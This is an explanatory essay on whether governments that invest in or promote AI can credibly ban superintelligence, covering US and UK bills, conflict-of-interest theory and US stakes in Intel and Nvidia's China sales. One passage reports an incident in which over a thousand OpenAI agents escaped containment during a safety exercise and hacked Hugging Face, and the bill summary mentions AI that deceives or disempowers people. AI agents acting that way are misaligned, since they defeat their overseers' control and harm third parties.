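# Governments as Investors and Promoters of AI: Can They Credibly Ban Superintelligence?

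## Superintelligence bans and the state's roles in the AI industry

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition on building artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability, or AI that builds better AI. It is narrower than a ban on all AI. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills for such a ban in 2026. Several of the governments that could enact one also hold shares in chipmakers, invest public money in AI companies, or have made the industry's growth a national goal. These interests give them a reason to avoid a ban, though governments may have ways to manage this conflict of interest that individuals lack.

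In everyday use, superintelligence means AI that surpasses both today's models and "artificial general intelligence", a system that would equal human reasoning (roughly the explanation in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). One route to it is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds a better one, which then does the same. The early part of this process is already visible. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that the models of Anthropic, a leading AI company, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself.

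The AI industry has several layers, and a state can own part of any of them or supply it with land, power and money. At the bottom layer, Nvidia designs processors for AI, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Intel in the United States make chips. Data centres house large numbers of these chips, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use the computing capacity to train the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Because that standard keeps rising, frontier developers are awkward to define in law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American bill's sponsors set the threshold for "advanced" AI at systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Such a threshold soon becomes outdated, because developers can get the same ability from less and less computing. *Datacenter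 Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour) cites an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train at first, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

### The case for prohibition

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, writing for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, cite that fall in cost to argue against a halt to new American data centres, a policy one might expect them to favour. They argue that companies barred from building more would put the money into better algorithms or move to the United Arab Emirates or China, and that existing data centres could run ever stronger models.

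Their proposal distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, meaning the chips, techniques and existing models that lead up to it. They think any country benefits from banning superintelligence unilaterally, because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. For precursors, which are useful in war, science and business, they want monitoring and regulation under an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. Countries that defy it would face export controls, sanctions or worse.

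States own and subsidise chips, data centres and shares in companies with products on sale, which fall almost entirely under precursors to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone, as ControlAI defines it, would therefore not directly affect most of a state's present holdings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares proposes a treaty to end the race to build it. The podcaster Rutt, who discussed the terms with Soares, records a comparison with a ban on uranium enrichment and a tentative view that the proposal is a mistake. The comparison fits precursors to superintelligence better than superintelligence itself, because enrichment is a step towards a bomb but also makes fuel for power stations.

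In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued that AI companies are openly racing to build machines that exceed people at every mental task. The interviewer, Jon Bateman, replied that many people see such talk as publicity aimed at investors. The difference may matter less than it seems for a government that owns shares in these companies, because if investors are paying for the hope of superintelligence, a ban would hurt the share price whether or not that hope is realistic.

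A softer demand has drawn wider support. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and more than 800 other prominent figures called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public consents to it, according to one signatory's commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the full bill on 23 September. In his announcement, Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

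The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of any AI that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first, as Stan reports it, covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers AI that can devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, had a wider first definition that included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, so it would also have banned AI that was only as good as people at those tasks.

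Most of the bill's reach, though, comes from its additional ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including a system's capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack, to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, objects that the sponsors credited today's models with two of these traits, hacking and automating research, in their own press release. On a literal reading, then, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already run. The objection is hard to answer because it rests on the sponsors' own claims about current models.

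A government with money in the AI industry has a large stake in how a ban is worded. Banning the precursor traits takes away products that its companies sell now, whereas banning machines that outperform people at most tasks takes away a future product.

According to Reason, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits. Because the ban covers funding, a public investment fund that put money into a frontier developer could be breaking the law, if the law binds the state at all.

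It is unclear whether the ban would cover government laboratories. The sponsors' summary applies it to any "person or entity" and doesn't mention them. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a ban on persons alone might not reach a laboratory of the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. "Entity" is a broader word, which suggests that the ban could include them. If a state forbids private companies to build superintelligence but exempts its own laboratories, it becomes the only lawful builder.

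Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on systems above the 10^25 threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release. Criminal penalties would cover both reckless and deliberate violations, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, an aim Sanders and Casar had set out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

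Some employees of frontier developers, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was nonetheless unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, had already called the idea "a profound mistake" that would forgo both medical advances and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the worry about superintelligence, but it did not endorse the bill and asked for a more measured approach. The bill has not become law, and if it does not pass into law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

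Casar has meanwhile turned to a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released in November 2026, he said it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. It is still unclear what the bill would forbid. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

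ControlAI drafted the British bill for Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament. Its definition covers AI that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capability to displace, circumvent or subvert human authorities. The bill would create new criminal offences, restrict precursors to such AI, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. But Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Whether it passes therefore depends largely on ministers, who also want the AI industry to grow.

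### Regulation, pause and ban

The American bill combines three distinct kinds of restraint. One is regulation, which lets work continue under conditions. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is a fairly strict example. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that developers of the most advanced systems would have to disclose their data, their architecture and the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a federal evaluation programme before deployment.

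A pause stops work for a set time or until some condition is met. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI's dangers. Heads of frontier developers have sometimes spoken in favour of pausing, but always with conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms.

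A ban on one line of development has no planned end, but it lets the rest of the industry continue. Casar, for example, spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

Regulation, pauses and bans affect the value of a state's holdings differently. Regulation raises costs, but a large company can often bear them better than its smaller rivals, so its shareholders may hardly mind. A pause delays income. A ban permanently cancels an expected product, and the loss to shareholders depends on how much of the current share price reflects that expectation. These categories overlap in practice. A moratorium that lasts until Congress passes a law is effectively a ban if Congress never passes one, and the 2025 call for prohibition is close to a long pause because it includes conditions for lifting the ban.

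### Owner, promoter, customer, regulator

A state can play four roles in the AI industry. As an owner, it holds stakes in companies, as the US government does in Intel and Gulf sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) do in AI companies. As a promoter, it works to make the industry grow through subsidies, land, electricity, computing capacity or diplomacy. President Donald Trump spoke in this role in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead over China. As a customer, it buys what the industry makes. Leahy and Alfour observe that armed forces already rely on AI in the Russo-Ukrainian war and the US conflict with Iran, which gives defence ministries a reason to want the next model. As a regulator, it sets and enforces limits, as the European Union does through its AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose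 models.

Politicians do not always see a tension between banning superintelligence and owning a stake in AI companies. Sanders, the leading advocate of a ban in Congress, also introduced a bill to give the federal government half the stock of the largest AI companies, as Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports.

When regulation means inspections and safety tests, a government can believe it is also helping the industry, since people buy more readily from an industry they trust. It cannot believe the same of a ban on superintelligence. As an owner, it would lose part of what it paid for; as a promoter, it would have to drop a goal it announced in public; and its army would go without a system that it fears a rival may build. Can a government with these roles still forbid what the leading AI companies are trying to build?

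## What a conflict of interest means when the interested party is a state

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the people who test and prescribe their drugs. The usual definition is from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003). It defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the job exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, typically money.

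In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report). The conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company has a conflict that same day, even if every prescription the doctor later writes is the right one. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, gives practical reasons for this definition. Outsiders can rarely work out what motivated a particular decision, the person who made it may not know either, and the people competent to judge it on its merits may be able to do so only after the damage is done. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what would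 follow from building superintelligence, that would be too late.

The National Academies committee counts money, promotion and recognition as secondary interests, and wanting them is not wrong in itself. Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the committee does not think it corrupts people more than the other interests do. This matters for governments because a minister's career can depend on an industry's growth even if the minister owns no shares in it.

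Thompson and the committee also grade the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway a decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the size of the interest relative to a person's income or an institution's budget, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent can review it. A decision on a superintelligence ban scores near the top on most of these factors in any country, because the primary interest is public safety and few bodies can overrule a national legislature. Countries differ mainly in the size and closeness of their stake.

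An institution can also have a conflict of interest, as when a university owns shares in a company whose drug its hospital is testing. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a later chapter of the same report, treats this as the university's own conflict and as harder to deal with, in some respects, than an individual's. A researcher's superiors can review the researcher's shareholdings because they usually gain nothing from them, but when the university holds the shares, the reviewers' jobs and reputations may depend on its financial health.

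A state is in the same position as the university but has one fewer remedy. A university with a conflict of interest can ask another institution's ethics board to review the trial, but a state can hardly ask another country's parliament to decide whether it should ban superintelligence.

Government ethics rules mostly don't cover conflicts in which the state itself is the interested party. The guidelines of the OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, define a conflict as one between an official's public duty and the official's "private-capacity interests". These include family ties, affiliations and talks about a future job as well as money, but they are always the official's own. Under this definition, a state could own half an AI company without having a conflict, provided its ministers held no shares and had no other private tie to the company.

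The same organisation does recognise the state's own conflict in its advice on state-owned companies. The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), revised in 2024, warn that a state which makes policy, regulates and owns companies in one market is both "a major market player and an arbitrator", and ask governments to keep these functions apart. The main worry there is unfair competition, since a regulator might favour the state's company over a private rival. A superintelligence ban would stop every developer, so the danger is instead that the state might spare the whole industry.

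The medical definition fits that danger better than the OECD's 2003 definition. For a government considering a ban, the primary interest is protecting the public from superintelligence, and the secondary interest is the state's stake in AI growth.

### Five things that resemble a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest can lead to corruption but is not itself corruption. Once a private interest has compromised an official's work, the OECD prefers the terms misconduct, abuse of office or corruption. A finance minister who worries about a chipmaker's dividends has taken no bribe and may be entirely honest.

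Regulatory capture doesn't require the government to own shares. The pressure comes from the industry, which lobbies, hires former officials or supplies the regulator with most of its information. A government stake creates pressure inside the government even if no company contacts officials. Capture and the government's own conflict of interest can still reinforce each other. The OECD warned in 2024 that unmanaged conflicts among officials can end with private interests "capturing the policy process".

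A government creates a dual mandate when it tells one ministry both to promote AI and to police it. The ministry's staff may then go easy on companies whose growth makes the ministry look successful. Giving the two jobs to separate ministries would end the dual mandate, but the state would still own any shares it held in AI companies.

Sunk-cost thinking is the mistake of letting money already spent influence a present decision. Suppose a state has spent $10 billion on a computing centre that would be just as useful after a ban, for weather forecasting and drug research. The ban would cost the state nothing more, so officials would be wrong to oppose it because of the $10 billion. But if the state owns shares in AI companies, a ban would cause it a real loss by reducing what it could sell them for.

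An ordinary policy trade-off is the hardest thing to distinguish from a conflict of interest. The National Academies committee calls the equivalent in medicine a conflict of obligation and gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. The doctor owes the patient confidentiality and other people protection, and neither duty plainly comes first, but this would not normally be called a conflict of interest.

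### When the profits are public money

A government might also argue that it has no conflict of interest, because dividends from its AI shares go to the treasury and pay for hospitals, schools and pensions, which makes the money a public interest too. On this view, weighing that money against the danger of superintelligence is like weighing jobs against pollution, which is an ordinary part of governing.

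Putting money to good use does not remove a conflict of interest. The Institute of Medicine regards a university's gifts and patents as sources of undue influence even though they pay for its primary missions, teaching and research. But this shows only that public money can distort a decision, and writing the decision down helps to show when it does.

Suppose a country's AI sector is worth V and a ban would cut that value by a fraction d. The owners lose V × d, which is a loss to society whether they are private citizens or the state. If the state owns a share s of the sector, it bears s × V × d of that loss. (Users and workers lose as well, but their losses don't depend on who the owners are.) A government that counts all losses equally should enact the ban when the harm it averts is greater than V × d, regardless of how much of the sector the state owns.

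The state's financial stake biases the decision only if the deciders count a dollar lost by the state as more than a dollar lost by anyone else. If w is the extra weight, they act as if the ban cost V × d plus w × s × V × d, and the second amount is the bias. The government is right to count the treasury's loss once, as part of society's loss, so the conflict of interest is the risk that it will count that loss more than once.

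In an invented example, a country's AI sector is worth $500 billion, a ban would cut that by 40 per cent, and ministers count each dollar the state loses as $1.50, so w is 0.5. The last row of the table assumes a milder ban that cuts the sector's value by only 10 per cent.

| | Loss to society | Loss to the state | Bias | Harm a ban must avert to win ministers' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State owns nothing | $200bn | $0 | $0 | $200bn |
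| State owns 10% | $200bn | $20bn | $10bn | $210bn |
| State owns 50% | $200bn | $100bn | $50bn | $250bn |
| State owns 10%, milder ban | $50bn | $5bn | $2.5bn | $52.5bn |

The bias is always a fraction w × s of society's loss, which is 5 per cent for the small holding and 25 per cent for the large one. A milder ban reduces the bias in money terms but does not change this fraction.

The bias also changes the outcome only when the decision is close. With the 10 per cent holding, ministers would wrongly reject a ban that averted $205 billion of harm. They would accept one that averted $1 trillion unless w were above 40, meaning that they counted each dollar the state lost as more than $41 lost by anyone else. If the danger is anything like what supporters of a ban describe, public shareholding alone should not be enough to block one.

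There is no agreed figure for the harm. A stake could affect the estimate as well as the weights, since ministers who hope that AI shares will rise may find the sceptics more persuasive without noticing why. The National Academies committee cites research suggesting that influence can work unconsciously and that even small gifts can have some effect. The formula leaves out this influence on the estimate, which could well be the larger problem.

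Some extra weight may also be justified because taxes discourage work and investment. Raising an extra dollar in tax might cost the economy $1.20, for example. A government that has to replace lost dividends with taxes would then be right to count each lost dollar as $1.20, and only the part of w above 0.2 would be bias.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics of public shareholding made a version of the conflict argument about AI in the summer of 2026. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, wrote that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the valuation of a company the government has backed. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (2026), they added that the problem is one of incentives and not simply of corruption. Both writers work at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and favour light regulation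 of AI, so they are hardly looking for ways to make a ban easier. Applied to superintelligence, the full argument has five premises:

1. The state has a stake in AI growth.
2. A superintelligence ban would lower the value of that stake.
3. The people who decide on the ban feel the loss.
4. They give it extra weight.
5. No arrangement inside the state removes that weight.

Therefore the state will not enact a ban, or will not keep one, or other people will not believe its promise to do so.

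#### The state has a stake

This is true of nearly all governments, not only the ones in question. A corporation tax of 20 per cent gives the treasury a fifth of a company's profits, much like owning a fifth of its shares without voting rights. If the state then buys 10 per cent of the company, its claim on the profits rises only from 20 to 28 per cent. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection that the economy already depends heavily on AI companies doing well, so public ownership of shares adds little. If that is right, the conflict argument applies to any government with an AI industry to tax, and selling the shares would do little to remove the conflict. Shares do, however, make the stake easier to see and tie it to particular companies.

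#### A ban would lower its value

Whether a ban does this depends on what it forbids. A narrow ban that left today's products on sale might even improve the companies' finances. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* attributes their lack of profit to the cost of training ever larger models, which a pause would save them.

That saving is smaller than it looks if share prices include hopes for superintelligence. Suppose that $200 billion of the invented country's $500 billion sector comes from products already on sale, and the other $300 billion from such hopes. A ban that spared every existing product would still cut the sector's value by 60 per cent. If share prices included no such hopes, the same ban would cost investors very little.

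If a narrow ban saves a developer money on training, chipmakers and data centres lose that income. Such a ban could conceivably benefit a state with shares in a developer and hurt a state with shares in a chipmaker.

A developer also would not keep its current profits for long by selling the same models. As computing needs fell, competitors could soon offer equivalent models at a much lower price. If only one country had banned superintelligence, foreign rivals might also offer better ones.

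A wider ban, such as the Sanders and Casar bill with its precursor traits, could cost investors present revenue as well as the future returns they hope for. A government worried about its holdings would therefore have a reason to argue for the narrow version, and so might a campaigner who wanted that government to accept any ban at all. The premise seems likely to be true of most bans, but d could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

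#### The deciders feel the loss

Legislators do not receive the dividends from public investments. They need votes, and they may lose none if a public investment fund has a bad year, particularly if the fund reports it after they have left office. Private firms respond to a financial loss because their owners bear it, whereas a government's loss affects its decision-makers only through the budget, press coverage or an election.

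An institution's financial interest does sometimes become a personal interest for the people who run it. The Institute of Medicine observes that the tenure of university heads may depend on their institution's finances, and the same is probably true of finance ministers. The evidence for ordinary voters is weaker. The discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum includes a guess that people would go on hating AI even if a public fund paid them a share of its profits. It also proposes a rough test, which would compare the views of people who have retirement savings, which nearly always include some AI shares, with the views of people who have none. The proposer concedes that differences in wealth and job security would make the result harder to interpret.

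#### They give it extra weight

The bias formula depends on this premise more than any other, and the support for it is indirect. Serkin (2006), a legal scholar, studied cases in which American local governments must compensate owners whose property their regulations have taken. He argues that local governments are averse to risk, so the prospect of one large payout may deter them from regulating even when they should. To correct for this, he proposes lowering the compensation they owe. A fall in a share price differs from a court judgment, and a national government can spread a loss over more taxpayers than a town can. But the argument here relies on the same mechanism, in which officials react to a loss on the public accounts more strongly than its size warrants.

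When the American government rescued the car industry in 2008 and 2009, the Treasury became a controlling shareholder in General Motors and a direct shareholder in Chrysler. Huddleston and DeHaven recall that this exposed both companies to political lobbying over plans to close dealerships and factories. Government ownership gave people who stood to lose from the closures an obvious place to complain.

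But private owners complain too, often more effectively. If private investors lobby hard against a ban while nobody lobbies for the treasury, ministers may count the investors' losses in full and partly overlook the state's. In that case w is negative, and public ownership makes a ban easier to pass. The formula allows w to be positive or negative but can't be used to predict which it will be.

The forum post goes further and offers a counterexample. It argues that funds built on oil money have not stopped Norway, or even the Gulf states, from taking the green transition seriously. This gives the argument some support, but Norway still sells oil and gas abroad, and promoting cleaner energy at home is much easier than closing the industry that paid for the fund.

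#### No arrangement removes the weight

The claim that no arrangement can work is hard to defend, because a single working arrangement would refute it. The usual proposal is to separate the owner from the regulator, as the OECD asks governments to do. Medical schools have tried something similar. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 94 per cent of the responding schools reported separating responsibility for research from responsibility for investments, though only 38 per cent had a policy on the institution's own financial interests. The Institute's committee found no systematic research on the effects of such policies, so it is unclear whether the separation helped.

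A state faces an added difficulty because the same leaders are ultimately responsible for both regulation and investment. A regulator can refuse a licence without consulting the body that holds the shares, but a superintelligence ban needs a cabinet or legislature, which also answers for the budget. Researchers have drawn three views of state ownership from tobacco, and these differ mainly on how much this overlap matters. The first is that ownership always works against restriction, the second is that the outcome depends on how the state arranges its roles, and the third is that ownership helps the state to restrict.

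#### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all five premises are true, a state may still accept a ban. The premises imply only that the threshold for accepting one is higher, by 5 per cent in the invented country with a 10 per cent holding.

Keeping a ban is a separate problem from passing one, because a state that still holds its shares would profit from repeal. Share prices fall after the law passes and repeal would bring the lost value back, so the loss that first discouraged the state from passing the ban becomes an incentive to end it. If the state sells after prices fall, it takes the loss but removes this incentive.

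The last part of the conclusion, that others will not believe the promise, needs much less support. A rival government can look up how many shares a state owns, but it cannot look up w. Thompson explains that people judge conflicts without knowing the decider's actual motives, and may reject even a sound decision if the secondary interest is conspicuous. An invested state with a w of zero could therefore still need to make its commitment credible, meaning hard to break or damaging to the state if broken.

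### Four cases

The definition should distinguish between cases that look alike. Everyone would agree that an official who privately owns AI shares, in a state that owns none, has a conflict of interest. The OECD guidelines cover this kind of conflict, and their straightforward remedy is for the official to sell the shares or leave the decision to a colleague who has none. In the formula, s is zero because the formula measures the state's stake, and these shares belong to the official.

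A minister may own no shares but have a prime minister who will judge them on the growth of the AI sector. The OECD definition probably does not cover this minister. The medical one does, because it includes professional advancement among secondary interests. The conflict could be larger than most shareholdings would produce. The growth target covers the whole sector, so the minister suffers from the whole of its fall, and s is in effect 1. In the invented country, an extra weight of only 0.1 would give a bias of $20 billion, twice what ministers with a 10 per cent shareholding and an extra weight of 0.5 produced. If the government ranked growth and public safety equally, this would be a conflict of obligation, because growth is part of the minister's duty. But if the government says that safety comes first, as governments generally do, growth is secondary and the minister has a conflict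 of interest.

A public pension fund that holds a world index, meaning a small piece of nearly every large listed company, has only a weak conflict of interest. If it had $300 billion, with a fifth of that in AI companies, a ban that cut their value by 40 per cent would cost the fund $24 billion, or 8 per cent. That is a real loss, but the managers buy whatever the index contains and have no say over legislation, and pensioners would feel the loss over decades. The fund also owns a piece of everything else, so a disaster caused by superintelligence would hurt it far more than a ban would. The conflict gets stronger as AI companies take up more of the index.

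A state with half the votes and half the dividends of its AI companies has the largest financial stake of the four. Sanders' bill for public ownership of AI stock would come close to this. As Huddleston and DeHaven describe it, the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful. Dividends give the state a reason to let the companies grow, but votes give it a chance to stop them from inside, without passing a law. A state could in principle keep the votes and waive the dividends, which would preserve that power and greatly reduce the temptation to let the companies grow. A state that took only the dividends would still have that temptation and could stop the companies only by law.

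## The United States as shareholder in chipmakers and recipient of chip revenue

The United States shares in Intel's gains but has almost no say in how the company is run. The Department of Commerce acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker in August 2025 and agreed to vote as Intel's directors recommend. The government also claims a share of what Nvidia earns from selling AI chips to China. These two arrangements are the clearest test so far of whether a financial interest gives the government a reason to regulate AI less strictly.

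### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States, and Intel had won grants under it before Trump returned to office. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said "we should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025).

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice that listed American companies must file after major events, sets out the terms. The government agreed to pay Intel about $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS money, which Intel would now get early, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. In return, Intel agreed to issue the government up to 433.3 million new shares at an average of $20.47 each, which was below the market price. The shares gave the government a 9.9 per cent stake in the company.

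The Commerce Department received 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the Pentagon money arrives. If some of that money never arrives, Commerce still gets half of the shares left in escrow, and Intel cancels the rest.

The department also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The warrants expire after five years, and the government can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. At the early November share price of $56.28, using them would bring a paper profit of about $8.7 billion. The warrants are presumably meant to discourage Intel from selling its factories, though a sale would also let the government make that profit.

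The government has no seat on Intel's board. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with exceptions for breaches of the agreement and for anything that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The government could hardly use these votes to stop Intel from supplying a superintelligence project.

The contract would not prevent a ban either. The Commerce Department can amend the terms on its own to comply with new federal law, as Intel warned its shareholders. Since late August 2026, the department has also been allowed to sell the shares it holds, but only in offerings spread across many investors. A government planning a ban could therefore sell first, but the sale would be public, and buyers might reasonably wonder whether the government had information they lacked.

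A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, lists the grant conditions that Commerce gave up. Intel no longer had to reach construction milestones before receiving money, give the department a share of unusually high cash flow from its projects, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. Some conditions remained, including limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries and a ban on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaks these, Commerce may still be able to demand some or all of the money back.

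In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that the money came "with no meaningful strings attached". That overstates the contract's leniency, but the exchange did leave the government with more shares and fewer conditions. This is an unpromising start for anyone worried about conflicts of interest, because Commerce gave up some of its power to direct the company just as it acquired a stake in the company's success.

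Intel doesn't seem to have had much choice. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's reporting on court papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which include notes of a call between a Commerce lawyer and Intel's chief financial officer. The lawyer warned against treating the offer as a negotiation and said that refusing it would have consequences he could not predict. Board materials quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) mention the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

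### What the stake is worth

The value of the government's Intel shares has fluctuated sharply. They were worth about $36 billion on 24 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that their value reached about $61 billion at the record close of 22 June and fell to about $24 billion by 6 November. These figures count all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow.

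The November figure is still 2.75 times what the government paid, but it is 60 per cent below the June figure, a fall that took less than five months and happened without any ban. A retired Intel engineer with a third of the household savings in the stock can't wait out such a swing, but Phillips thinks Washington can, because it paid with grants and doesn't need the shares to cover its bills.

### The rest of the portfolio

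Intel is the largest holding in a government portfolio that has grown quickly. The fullest public list, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes thirty deals announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total as of July 2026. Commerce took part in seventeen, the Defense Department in seven, the Development Finance Corporation (a federal development bank) in six and the Energy Department in two. Those add up to thirty-two, presumably because some deals involve two agencies. By 1 December the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, though counts of companies and deals aren't directly comparable.

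The $26.7 billion is a total of announced deals. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found that some were signed agreements while others were closer to term sheets, which set out what the parties intend to agree. Nine quantum computing deals that Commerce announced in a single week are in the second group.

Most of the deals also have little to do with AI. When the list had sixteen deals, nine were in critical minerals, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. Intel accounts for a third of the money. The table shows roughly how much a superintelligence ban would matter to some of the other holdings.

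| Company | What the government has | Likely exposure to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 per cent of the shares, plus warrants | Direct, through demand for data-centre chips |
| xLight, which is developing equipment for making advanced chips | Equity stake | Direct but distant, since a prototype test is due in 2028 |
| Nine quantum computing companies | Proposed stakes, mostly unfinished | Slight |
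| Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors | Option to buy 20 per cent | Indirect, through demand for electricity |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | About 15 per cent | Slight |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share" with a veto over major decisions | Almost none |

A ban could also affect the Westinghouse investment. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the administration wants more reactors partly because AI uses so much electricity. A ban that reduced the need for computing would weaken the case for building them, although homes and factories can use the same power. The exposures in the table are estimates, and the one for Intel depends on how much of its share price reflects hopes for far stronger AI.

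All of this is hard to check. Roytburg found no official list of the government's holdings, and privately held companies make no public filings about their new shareholder. Budget rules count a share purchase as spending and have almost no way to record a later gain, so no budget document showed the rise in Intel's value. Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear statutory authority to own shares. When the government bought into banks and carmakers in 2008, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but the new portfolio has neither.

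If ministers or officials started to favour these companies, outsiders would have few ways of finding out. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the Intel deal "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Most countries with such a fund publish at least outline accounts for it.

### A share of chip sales to China

The arrangement with Nvidia involves no shares, but CSIS compares it to an equity stake because it can bring the government money when a company does well. Unlike the Intel stake, the arrangement also directly involves a security restriction.

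For several years Washington had limited sales of advanced chips to China, fearing they would help the country's armed forces and AI developers. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China even the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the limits. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there, and its rival AMD sell the MI308, in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. About four months later it allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for 25 per cent of the revenue.

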